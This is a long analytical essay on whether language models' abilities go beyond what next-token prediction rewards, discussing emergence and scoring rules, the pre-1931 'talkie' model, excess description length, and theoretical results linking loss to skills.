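Increasing prediction accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 is a large improvement, but it raises the exact-match score to only 11 per cent. The smaller step from 0.8 to 0.95 adds 49 points. On a test of a few dozen questions, the model at 0.5 would almost certainly score zero, and an observer would conclude that it had no ability.

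When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by the number of edits needed to correct each answer, the jumps became gradual curves. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, appeared under one of two scoring rules, exact match or a multiple-choice grade. They then deliberately produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough rule.

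The argument is convincing for many of the published curves. Exact match is still appropriate for some purposes, since someone who needs a correct sum gains little from nine correct digits out of ten. The argument also doesn't cover every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) reports tasks on which models performed no better than chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain value, even under smooth scoring rules.

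More recent work mostly accepts the scoring effect and studies what remains once it is removed. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) tries to forecast when abilities will appear. Fine-tuning on a task makes the ability show up in smaller models, and the size of this shift helped to predict, in some cases, whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have it. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) attributes some jumps to chance. At a given size, some random starting values lead to the ability and others do not, and the odds improve gradually as models grow. A researcher who trains one model of each size may then see a leap even though the odds changed smoothly. The 2026 work on sparse attention patterns likewise found abrupt learning at unpredictable moments. So as of 2026, a jump in a published curve may reflect the scoring rule, chance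 in a single run or a real threshold, and an observer cannot tell which from the curve alone.

### A model that stops at 1930

Contamination would not matter if a model's training text were older than what it is tested on. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford built such a model, called talkie. In *Introducing talkie* (2026), they describe it as a "vintage" language model, one that learns only from historical text. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a modern twin, with the same architecture and amount of computation, on FineWeb, a collection of web pages.

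They then tested whether a model with no knowledge of digital computers could write Python, a language that dates from 1991. They used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, on a series of vintage models and modern twins of increasing size. Each prompt contained a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, followed by the problem. A problem counted as solved if at least one of a hundred attempts was correct.

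The pass@100 rule counts a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts succeeds, which makes it much more lenient than exact match. A model with a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt will solve a problem at least once in 100 attempts with probability 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 per cent. A capability in Harding and Sharadin's sense requires reliable success, which pass@100 does not measure.

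Levine and colleagues chart the results on a scale that ends at 25 per cent. The vintage models did far worse than their twins, which were trained on web text that included code, but they improved slowly and steadily as training computation grew. Levine and colleagues report that every correct solution was either a one-line program, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to an example in the prompt. In the most interesting case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet. The task was to write the function that decodes it. Talkie copied the encoding function and changed one plus sign to a minus sign.

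The authors think this change suggests that talkie understands inverse functions. It may, but the evidence is thin, because a model that copied the nearest function and varied a symbol at random would sometimes make the same change in a hundred attempts. It would help to know how often talkie changed the sign that matters and how often it changed something else.

Even so, the experiment roughly measures one surplus capability. Pre-1931 text contains no Python, so getting Python right cannot have lowered the training loss. Talkie's Python ability must come from abilities that training on the old text did reward, perhaps continuing a pattern, following a worked example or handling algebra and ciphers. At this scale the surplus is small. Most of the twin's advantage presumably comes from the code it trained on, so programming in a modern model is largely a rewarded capability.

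Besides their exposure to code, the twins differ in the quality of their training text. Old text has to be transcribed from paper, and the software that does this makes many mistakes. In a controlled comparison, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised the figure to 70 per cent. Transcription errors could therefore explain part of talkie's deficit in any subject. On general tests, removing questions that would make no sense to a reader in 1930 closed about half of the gap between the twins, and the two models performed similarly on core language understanding and numeracy.

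The style of the questions also affects scores. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a vintage model, TypewriterLM, and compared several models on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, where guessing scores 25 per cent. They selected questions on timeless subjects such as cooking and fishing, then used a modern model to rewrite some of them in the prose of around 1800.

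| Model | Parameters | Training text | Timeless questions in modern English | Rewritten questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | before 1931 | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1700–1913 | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.55 billion | up to 2019 | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | up to 2025 | 66.2% | 54.0% |

Qwen3-4B leads talkie by 15 points on HellaSwag in modern English, but by under 2 points when the questions are rewritten in older prose. Luo and colleagues attribute the change to style. Contamination might also contribute, because HellaSwag is public and a rewritten question no longer matches a memorised one. But TypewriterLM, which cannot have memorised modern test questions, gained nearly 4 points from the rewriting, so style must have a real effect. The modern and older-prose scores also cover somewhat different sets of questions, so small differences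 between them are weak evidence.

Text from after talkie's cutoff date leaked into its training data, although Levine and colleagues call vintage models free of contamination "by construction". An earlier version with 7 billion parameters contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the 13-billion version contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Misdated documents and modern introductions to old books can get past a date filter. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in their own model to periodicals that a library had catalogued by the year the series began, so much later volumes passed the filter.

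They also estimated how much talkie knows about events after its cutoff. They asked a version of talkie fine-tuned for conversation about 1,744 historical events and had another model judge the answers. For events before the cutoff, it gave the right year and other correct details 34.5 per cent of the time. For the 1,025 later events, it did so 0.0 per cent of the time, or 0.9 per cent (about nine events) when the judge ignored the year. The leak is small by this measure, although the questions covered only well-known events and would not detect a stray page of computer code in the training data. But talkie's correct programs were so simple and so close to the examples in the prompt that no such page is needed to explain them.

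A later experiment with the same two models was more surprising. A developer fine-tuned talkie on 100,000 recorded sessions of software repair and tested it on 446 real faults in Python projects from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The model's description, *talkie-1930-coder*, reports that it repaired 4.48 per cent, an average of 20 faults per run over five runs. The web twin, fine-tuned on sessions from the same collection, repaired 5.75 per cent, or nearly 26 faults, according to ricdomolm's *talkie-web-coder*. Runs varied by several repairs, so the gap of about six is not much larger than the noise.

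After fine-tuning on 100,000 sessions, a model pretrained without any knowledge of computers scored almost as well as one pretrained on the modern web. Pretraining on any large body of prose may supply general machinery that transfers well to code. Alternatively, the sessions might teach nearly as much to a network with no pretraining. Fine-tuning an untrained network on the same sessions would distinguish these explanations. Both scores are also low, and the models may differ more on harder faults.

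### Skill relative to priors and experience

Talkie's one-line programs would be unremarkable from a model trained on millions of programs. François Chollet based a definition of intelligence on this intuition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He therefore defined intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skill, given its priors (what it has at the start) and its experience (what it receives in training).

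Chollet measures all of these in terms of the length of computer programs. Write S for the shortest program that solves a task at the required level in new situations, S<sub>train</sub> for the shortest program that performs best in the training situations, and H for length in bits. The generalisation difficulty of the task is

$$GD = \frac{H(S \mid S_{\text{train}})}{H(S)}$$

The numerator is the length of what one must add to the training solution to obtain the full solution. If the training solution already handles every new situation, the difficulty is 0. If it is useless there, the difficulty is 1. Priors P are the share of the solution that the system contains at the start. Experience E adds up, over the course of training, the share of the solution that each piece of data provides and the system still lacks. Leaving aside the weights that Chollet gives to different tasks, his measure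 averages this ratio over the tasks in question:

$$\frac{GD}{P+E}$$

If a task's solution is 1,000 bits long and the training solution lacks 300 of them, GD is 0.3. Two systems start with 400 bits of the solution, so P is 0.4 for both. One learns the other 600 bits the first time it sees them, so its E is 0.6 and its ratio is 0.3. The other needs to see the same information five times, so its E is 3.0 and its ratio is about 0.09, though both end with the same skill.

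No general procedure can compute the length of the shortest program for a task, so in practice the formula is more useful for designing tests than for calculating scores. Applying it to language models also requires deciding whether pretraining counts as experience or as part of the starting point. If it counts as experience, a modern model's skill at Python comes from an enormous amount of experience, while talkie's is a modest skill acquired from a handful of examples. If the pretrained network is the starting point, everything it learned in pretraining is a prior. The second choice suits someone who wants to know what a little further training adds to an existing model, which can be measured.

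### Excess description length

Fine-tuning can improve a model's score by eliciting a capability it already had or by teaching it a new one, and the scores before and after can be the same either way. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish the two cases by how much information the model had to absorb.

Their measure starts from a standard result about codes. If a model gives probability p to an outcome, an efficient code based on the model needs −log<sub>2</sub> p bits to transmit that outcome, which is the model's loss in bits instead of nats. Now imagine that Alice has a set of questions with their correct answers, or labels, and Bob has only the questions. Both hold identical copies of a model and have agreed on how to train it. Alice sends the first label in a code based on the model's prediction, and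 both of them train their copies on it. She sends the second label in a code based on the updated model, and so on. By the end, Bob has all n labels and the same trained model as Alice. The total cost is the prequential description length,

$$\mathrm{MDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)$$

where ℓ is the loss on label y<sub>i</sub> for question x<sub>i</sub>, and θ<sub>i−1</sub> is the model after training on the first i − 1 examples.

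Some of this cost would arise however well the model had learned, because even the final model cannot predict every label with certainty. To estimate that part, Donoway and colleagues take the final model's average loss on new examples, L<sub>test</sub>, and multiply it by n. The excess description length, or EDL, is the difference:

$$\mathrm{EDL}=\mathrm{MDL}-n\,L_{\text{test}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-L_{\text{test}}\right]$$

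Each term is the number of extra bits Alice needed to send a label because the model had not finished learning when she sent it. If training never raises the expected loss on new examples, every term is zero or positive on average, and so is the sum.

The formula has to use the final model's loss on new examples. Suppose the labels are coin tosses. Each takes one bit to send, and a model that memorises all of them still has a loss of one bit on each new toss, so the EDL is zero. If the formula used the final model's loss on the training labels instead, the memorised tosses would count as knowledge.

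In a made-up example with yes-or-no questions, two models start by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per label, and both end at 0.1 bits, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 93 per cent. Model A can already do the task but doesn't at first apply that ability to these questions. Its losses on the first eight labels are 1.0, 0.2, and then 0.1 six times. Model B has to learn the task, and its losses are 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The losses total 1.8 bits for A and 5.0 bits for B. Subtracting 8 × 0.1 from each total leaves an EDL of 1.0 bit for A and 4.2 bits for B.

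The same losses show how test loss changes with the size of the training set, if we treat each model's loss on the next label as its test loss at that point and assume that both models stay at a loss of 0.1 after the eighth label.

| Training examples | EDL per example, model A | EDL per example, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
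| 16 | 0.06 | 0.26 |

The figure for A falls from the start because the first example produced nearly all the improvement. The figure for B rises while the examples build on one another, then falls once the model has learned the task. Donoway and colleagues propose the first pattern as a sign of elicitation and the second as a sign of teaching.

They report both patterns in models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In their most persuasive experiment, they first taught a model a skill such as multiplication in a different notation. A task that had shown the teaching pattern then showed the elicitation pattern, and the information it required fell by a factor of 10 to 100. *Bits That Count*, which tests the measure on several families of models, reports that a few bits in a single example can sometimes unlock a large fraction of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent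 Capabilities in Language Models* similarly reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement that fine-tuning can bring.

A small amount of information can have a large effect on a model when the skill is already in place. If a model could use either of two complete skills, one bit is enough to select between them, and the model then saves up to a bit on every later question. In explaining this effect, Donoway and colleagues write that the information a label carries about the underlying rule can greatly exceed the label's own entropy. The effect doesn't require this, and on average it is impossible, because the mutual information between two quantities is never larger than the entropy of either.

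When a model has to learn an answer format, such as beginning every reply with "The answer is", it absorbs information unrelated to the ability, which can cause an early fall in EDL per example that looks like elicitation. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the tokens of the answer itself. The result also depends on the learning rate and other details of training, so comparisons require the same training procedure. The theory so far covers training on labelled examples, not reinforcement learning.

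### Evidence that the objective rewarded an ability

A test score does not show whether the ability it measures lowered the training loss or raised the reward. When test answers appear in the training text (contamination), memorising them lowers the loss, so a contaminated score can reflect something that training rewarded, namely recall of those answers. A high score on new questions is evidence of a broader skill, but training may have rewarded that skill or produced it as a by-product.

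The shape of a capability's growth curve is no better a guide to whether training rewarded it. Smooth growth is expected if training rewarded each small improvement, but a by-product can also grow smoothly along with the ability that produces it. A sudden jump doesn't show that reward was absent either, since training may have favoured a rare skill long before the model had the capacity to learn it.

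The vintage models provide stronger evidence because their makers controlled which abilities the training text could reward. Talkie's Python test still does not identify which of those abilities made the simple programs possible. Identifying them would require removing candidates such as ciphers or algebra from the text and training again. Failure would also be hard to interpret, because a larger model might succeed. Chollet's ratio can express how far talkie had to generalize from old prose to Python, but not what made that generalization possible.

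A low EDL with the declining pattern indicates that an ability was nearly ready before fine-tuning began, so the fine-tuning objective did not create it. Pretraining might have rewarded the ability, left it to chance or produced it as a by-product, and EDL could be equally low in all three cases. Measuring EDL for talkie and its twin on the same Python examples would help distinguish these cases, since only the twin had programs in its pretraining text. Epiplexity, a related measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, describes the text rather than the history of one ability. A more direct approach is to check whether models with equal pretraining loss have the same abilities.

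## How much does good prediction already require?

The simplest explanation for capabilities that seem to exceed the training objective is that good prediction already requires most of them. Text records the results of people's reasoning and of events in the world, so a model that predicts text very well must have some way of working out those results. On this view, people who are surprised by a model's abilities have underestimated how hard prediction is.

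### From prediction to understanding

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, made the argument several times in 2023. In his best-known example, the detective in a novel is about to name the culprit on the last page, and the reader has to predict the next word, which is the name. In *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), a transcript of his conversation with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, he calls text a projection of the world and argues that a network can compress text very well only by learning some representation of the process that produced it. He cited an early OpenAI experiment in which a small network, trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, developed a unit that tracked whether the review was favourable.

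Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to it. He was more careful in a talk at Stanford, Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI [Entire Talk]* (2023), where he said that understanding is hard to define for a network, but prediction error is easy to measure and optimise, so developers optimise that. On this weaker version of the claim, prediction is a stand-in for understanding, and a model might improve at one without the other.

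The detective novel doesn't settle which form is right, because a model that had seen many such novels could favour the least suspicious character without following the clues. A cleaner example comes from *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute where Soares works. It supposes that somewhere on the internet is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, then the two primes, such as 8,633, 89, 97. The person who made the list chose 89 and 97 and multiplied them, but the model sees 8,633 first and has to find the factors.

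Suppose each number is a single token. A model that cannot factor, and assigns equal probability to each of the 21 two-digit primes, has a loss of about 3 nats on the first factor. A model that can factor has a loss of almost zero. With numbers this small, a model could instead memorise the answers, since only 231 such products exist. With ten-digit primes there are about 80,000 trillion products, too many to store in any table, so a model can predict the first factor reliably only by factoring the product.

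Writing such a line takes one multiplication, while predicting it requires factoring, which is far harder. Yudkowsky concludes that a predictor may have to be more capable than the writer. He also gives less artificial examples. The results section of a scientific paper reports experimental outcomes that the researchers may not have been able to foresee. A good predictor also has to predict which mistakes people will make, which is different from being prone to those mistakes.

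Readers of the post objected to its claim that the training task is "harder than being an actual human". Humans don't perform perfectly at their own tasks either, so the claim compares a perfect score on one task with ordinary performance on another. One reader pointed out that knowing the lowest possible loss doesn't help much in predicting the loss a particular system will reach. Another replied that a weaker claim is enough for the argument, namely that the objective keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. The list of primes is enough to establish this weaker claim. But Yudkowsky says that GPT models obviously won't predict the factors of large numbers, so the list also illustrates an ability that training rewards but doesn't produce.

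### Text that a tester cannot tell apart

Cao and Vempala state the argument mathematically, in a theorem about testers, which they call distinguishers. A tester is a program that reads the opening of a document and the next k tokens, then either flags those k tokens or doesn't. It might flag ungrammatical sentences, for example, or wrong steps in a calculation. Its advantage is the difference between how often it flags the model's continuations and how often it flags the real ones, averaged over all positions in real documents. If no tester up to a given size has an advantage greater than a small number ε, the model's text is called ε-indistinguishable from the training distribution over k tokens.

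A model whose loss was close enough to the minimum would pass this test automatically. If δ is the model's excess loss per token, meaning its loss above the entropy of the text, then no tester of any size has an advantage greater than

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\delta}{2}}$$

But with an excess of 0.2 nats and a window of ten tokens, the formula gives a bound of 1, which any tester satisfies. Cao and Vempala's theorem is useful because it covers models still far from the minimum.

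The proof starts from a model q and a tester that catches it with advantage a. Whatever gives the model away is something that it could correct. Cao and Vempala reduce the probability of every continuation that the tester flags, by a factor of e<sup>−a</sup>, and rescale so that the probabilities again add up to one. Overlapping windows can't all be corrected at once, so they cut the text into consecutive blocks of k tokens, choose the best of the k possible starting points, and correct each block. This lowers the next-token loss by at least

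$$\frac{a^2}{4k}$$

For an advantage of 0.1 and a window of ten tokens, the improvement is at least 0.00025 nats per token.

They then show that a slightly larger network can make this correction by itself. They work with recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and keep a fixed-size list of numbers as memory. The larger network contains the original network, the tester, and a second copy of the original's memory for trying out possible continuations.

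The last step shows that someone can find a suitable network by minimising the loss, without knowing which testers there are. If a tester could catch the lowest-loss network of a given size with an advantage above ε, a slightly larger network would have a loss lower by more than ε²/4k. So if the best network of the next size up doesn't improve by that much, no such tester exists. The number of improvements that large is limited, because the loss starts at or below that of uniform guessing and can't go below zero. With 50,000 possible tokens, k at 10 and ε at 0.1, there can be at most about 43,000 of them as the network grows. Someone who picks a starting size at random from a range ten times as long therefore has at least a 90 per cent chance of picking a suitable one.

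This improves on the intuition about detective novels. If the training text contains correct derivations that a small network can check, then a network that minimises the loss must also produce correct derivations up to k tokens long, with an error rate of about ε, even if training doesn't reward correctness separately.

The assumptions are strong, however. Training has to find the best network of its size, measured on the whole distribution of text rather than on a sample. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find that network. How much text training would need is an open question. Li and colleagues address a related question for transformers by bounding how well low loss carries over from the training text to new text.

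The network's size grows only polynomially with k, but it also needs an enormous amount of time. To correct its probabilities, it runs through every possible continuation of k tokens, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and k = 10 there are about 10<sup>47</sup> of them. A network with that much time could factor numbers by trying every answer. Real models do a fixed and much smaller amount of computation per token. Cao and Vempala prove that, if factoring is as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient model that writes from left to right can reproduce a text of large products followed by their factors. A program that chose the primes first could easily produce the same text.

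### Combinations of skills

The indistinguishability theorem is about whole distributions of text, not skills. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, try to connect the loss to skills directly. They start from the puzzle that making a model and its training text ten times larger reduces the loss only slightly but can greatly change what the model can do.

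Their answer is that most of the loss is the entropy of the text. They use a version of the formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to their Chinchilla models, with a first term of 1.61 where DeepMind published 1.69. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

$$L = 1.61 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The first term is the entropy, and the other two make up the excess, which reflects the model's shortcomings. For 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.05, of which 0.44 is excess. With ten times as much of both, the loss falls by only 11 per cent, to 1.83, but the excess halves to 0.22.

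Arora and Goyal illustrate the excess with a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers know that "they" means the councilmen. If a model is asked who feared violence and gives each group a probability of one half, its loss is log 2, or 0.69 nats. All of that loss is excess, since a person would have no doubt. Ordinary text doesn't contain such questions, but a model that misreads pronouns will also make worse predictions about the sentences that follow.

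The theory models this by assuming that an unknown process generates each short piece of text by drawing several skills at random, and that a reader needs all of them to understand the piece. Multiple-choice questions test whether the language model has understood. The theory also assumes that the model's average loss on these questions stays within a small factor, such as 1.1, of its excess loss on the text. Competence at a skill is the model's success rate on questions about pieces that require it, and competence at a combination of four skills is its success rate on questions about pieces that require all four.

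Suppose the model fails on a tenth of the pieces. Because skills are combined at random, these failures can't all fall on a few skills. Any large collection of pieces involves nearly every skill in close to its usual proportion, so the model must do reasonably well at most skills. The same counting argument applies to pairs and larger combinations of skills, with somewhat weaker guarantees. Arora and Goyal prove that competence at combinations improves almost as fast as competence at single skills.

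Most of these combinations can't have occurred in training. With 10,000 skills, there are about 400 trillion sets of four. If ten trillion tokens of training text make up 100 billion pieces, each using eight skills, the text contains at most 7 trillion sets, under 2 per cent of the total. A model competent at a tenth of all sets must therefore be competent at many whose four skills never appeared together in a piece of training text.

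The conclusion is plausible, but much of it follows from the theory's assumption that the model achieves a low loss on new text, which is full of combinations that the training text lacked. The theory doesn't explain how training achieves this. It relies on the scaling formula, which summarizes experiments, and Arora and Goyal acknowledge that the formula implies a strong inductive bias. If the theory's assumptions hold, low test loss brings combined skills with it, but the low test loss itself depends on something besides the objective. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that skills are drawn at random. Real writers combine some skills constantly and others never, and a model could fail at a combination that almost no one uses without much effect on its loss. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) uses a similar graph but makes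 advanced skills depend on simpler ones, and a model in it acquires compositional abilities only after enough texts in which pairs of skills occur together.

### Loss and test scores

If good prediction requires these abilities, models with the same loss should have roughly the same scores. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested this by training more than 30 models with the same architecture and tokenizer on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. About every 43 billion tokens during training, they tested three of the models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on twelve sets of tasks, from trivia and reading comprehension to examinations and mathematical word problems.

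Scores rose as the loss fell. On the trivia questions, the rank correlation between score and loss was −0.996, where −1 would mean that every fall in the loss came with a higher score. This correlation is limited evidence, because almost any two measures that improve during training will correlate. The better evidence is that the three models fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly had about the same scores when their losses were equal. The same was largely true of 28 smaller models that the team trained separately.

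Du and colleagues found that scores on two examination sets and two sets of word problems rose above chance only when the loss fell below about 2.2, the same threshold for all four. Nothing in the average loss indicated this threshold in advance. They suggest that these tasks are simply harder, and that a model can fit some patterns in its text well while still fitting others badly.

They also checked published results for Meta's LLaMA models, where scores again mostly followed a single curve. The exception was the largest model, with 65 billion parameters, which did worse than smaller models at the same loss during the first tenth of its training. Smoothing in the published curves may be the cause, but they couldn't check. They point out that average loss doesn't strictly have to determine performance on a task. A model's loss on a test question is a different quantity from its average loss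 on the corpus, and if the corpus contains nothing like the question, other factors such as the model's size may matter.

Later tests gave mixed results on how far the relationship extends. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compared about 30 public models from different developers and found that their average benchmark scores rose almost linearly with how well they compressed text. But averages over many benchmarks hide differences between tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho found that task performance scaled predictably in only 39 per cent of the cases they examined, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. The loss is thus a good guide to a model's overall ability when the training text stays the same, but it predicts any single ability less reliably.

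### Embers of autoregression

McCoy, Yao and colleagues looked for evidence of the training objective in models' mistakes. They reasoned that a model shaped by predicting internet text should do best on tasks that are common in that text and on questions whose answers are probable text. They expected this to hold even for tasks with a single correct answer, where probability ought to be irrelevant.

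One of their tasks was to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the messages when the answer was a probable sequence of words, and 13 per cent when it was an improbable one. It also did better with a shift of thirteen places, which people use online to hide spoilers, than with rarely used shifts. It was also better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

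A simple calculation shows how a predictor might behave like this. Suppose the model decodes imperfectly, so that the coded letters favour the right word over a similar one by only ten to one. If the right word is a hundred times rarer in that context, the odds become ten to one against it, and the model gives it a probability of about 9 per cent. If it is a hundred times more common, the odds are a thousand to one in its favour. A model that decoded perfectly would not need to use the words' probabilities. The effect therefore results from both the training objective and the model's limited ability to decode. Training has given the model strong expectations about English but only a weak ability to decode, because the text offered far more practice at predicting English than at decoding.

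These results support the view that the training objective explains *which* abilities a model has. Someone who assumed GPT-4 had learned a general skill of following procedures wouldn't have predicted them. They also count against the strongest version of the argument from prediction, since GPT-4 predicted text very well but couldn't reliably apply a rule a child can learn.

Reasoning models have had further training, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out long chains of steps before they answer. In *When a Language Model Is Optimized for Reasoning, Does It Still Show Embers of Autoregression?* (2024), McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests on an early one, OpenAI's o1. It did much better than earlier models, above all on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But its accuracy at decoding messages still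 ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable, and it used fewer steps when the answer was probable. The further training greatly reduced the effect of the prediction objective without removing it. A stronger model might decode every message correctly, and researchers would then have to look for the effect in harder tasks.

### What low loss does not guarantee

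Even with all these results, training can reward an ability that the model never acquires. The clearest example is factoring products of large primes, which would lower the loss, but no known method is fast enough to fit inside a network. For a different reason, the small models of Huang and colleagues never learned rare tasks, even though training rewarded them. The claim that prediction requires an ability applies to a perfect predictor, or at least a very good one. To explain why an actual model has the ability, one has to add that the model was large enough, that the text gave it enough practice, and that gradient descent could reach the ability by small steps.

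Rarity also weakens the indistinguishability theorem. The tester's advantage is an average over all positions in the text. If one token in a million is the answer to a multiplication, about ten in every million ten-token windows contain one, so a tester that flags wrong answers can't have an advantage much above 0.00001. A model that got every multiplication wrong would still count as indistinguishable at an ε of 0.01. To rule this out, ε would have to be below 0.00001, but Cao and Vempala's bound on the size of the network grows as 1/ε<sup>4</sup>, which at 0.00001 is already 10<sup>20</sup> before any other factor. The theorem is therefore strong evidence that common and easily checked features of text come with low loss, but it offers very little evidence that rare skills do.

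Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) argues by analogy with evolution. Evolution shaped people for survival and reproduction, but someone solving an equation isn't thinking about either. Similarly, a model shaped by prediction can do ordinary mathematics. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks "next-token predictor" describes how a model computes. But the essay adds that every human faculty can be explained through its effects on survival and reproduction. Wright's reply to Wallace shows that this leaves out the facts that make a by-product come with a useful ability.

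The largest gap in the argument from prediction concerns inputs that the training text doesn't contain. Cao and Vempala's testers receive only openings taken from real documents, and Du and colleagues measured loss on text from the training mixture. In a 2023 interview with Patel, Sutskever argued that because a model learns how ordinary people's thoughts produce their behaviour, it should be able to work out "to a pretty decent degree" what a person of far greater ability would do, even if no such person exists. That may be true, but good prediction doesn't establish it, because no such person wrote any of the training text and so the loss never measured predictions about one. In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel that models seem to generalise inadequately, and that this might help explain why they do so much better on tests than in real use. Two models could predict ordinary writers equally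 well and still make different predictions about a far more able person. Arora and Goyal note that even on familiar language tasks, models with the same loss can differ somewhat.

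## Can two models with the same loss have different capabilities?

Two models can have the same loss and behave differently, because the loss depends only on what a model does with text from the source of its training data. Reizinger and colleagues use this fact to make the main argument that surplus capabilities need a separate explanation. They hold that even perfect prediction would not guarantee some of the most useful things language models do.

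### The saturation regime

Theories of deep learning mostly concern the interpolation regime, in which a network has fitted its training data almost perfectly. Many settings of the weights achieve this, but some do badly on new data from the same source, so theorists ask why training tends to find one with a low test loss. Reizinger and colleagues consider models that have also reached the lowest possible test loss. They call this the saturation regime, a term from *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022). If several models share that minimum, test loss cannot show which is better.

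Non-identifiability means that we cannot distinguish two different models by their loss on the data, even with unlimited data. Reizinger and colleagues describe three kinds.

- **Functional:** two models make the same predictions on everything the source can produce, but different ones on prompts that it cannot produce.
- **ε-non-identifiability:** a model comes within a small distance ε of the source in KL divergence, but lacks a property that the source has.
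- **Parameter:** two models make the same predictions on every input but have different weights, so further training may change them differently.

The functional kind follows from the way the KL divergence breaks up. Write h for any opening of a text, including the empty one. The divergence between the source p and the model q is then a sum with one term for each opening:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{h} p(h)\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid h)\big)$$

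Each term compares the two predictions of the next token after h, weighted by how often h occurs. Predictions after an impossible opening therefore have zero weight in the sum. A perfect model would never write such an opening, but a user can type one, and the model will still assign probabilities to the next token.

### Balancing letters after an impossible opening

Legal strings in the letter-balancing experiment obey two rules: they contain equal numbers of a's and b's, and no a follows a b. Reizinger and colleagues trained a small five-layer transformer on all such strings of up to 256 letters, then prompted it with all 256 possible eight-letter strings of a's and b's. Only five of these prompts can be completed into legal strings. Of the other 251, four, such as *aaabbbbb*, already have too many b's, and the rest have an a after a b. Rule extrapolation means completing one of these 251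 prompts so that the counts match, even though the result can't be legal.

One way to decide when to stop is to keep a running count and write b's until the two letters are equally frequent. Another is to note how many a's came before the first b and stop when the string is twice that long. The two methods always agree on legal strings, so the training data cannot favour either. They disagree after the prompt *aaabaaba*, which has six a's and two b's. The first method writes four more b's. The second counts three a's before the first b and stops at once, because the string is already longer than six letters.

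The two comparison models had an additional loss on continuations of impossible prompts. These continuations always left one letter too many in the adversarial version and balanced the counts in the oracle version.

| Training | Validation loss | Balanced completions, average | Range over runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% | 33.9–62.9% |
| Adversarial | 0.0223 | 0% | 0% |
| Oracle | 0.0199 | 83% | 63.4–100% |

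The model that balances best also has the lowest loss, but the losses differ by only about 0.002. That is a poor explanation for a gap of 83 percentage points, particularly since the researchers produced the gap directly through training.

The 43.7 per cent, an average over 20 random starting values, is harder to interpret. Reizinger and colleagues put chance at zero, the score of an untrained network. But 69 of the 251 impossible prompts already contain four a's and four b's, so a model that always stopped at once would score 27.5 per cent. Another 89 have too many a's. A model that added b's to those, stopped when the counts matched, and never corrected a surplus of b's would balance 158 of the 251, or 62.9 per cent, the same score as the best ordinary run. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests a modest reading in which the network learned to write b's until the counts match,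 which training rewards, and this procedure also balances many of the impossible prompts.

On that reading, rule extrapolation is a by-product of a rewarded capability. The objective explains why the network balances legal strings, but an inductive bias is needed to explain why it learned a method that also works on illegal ones.

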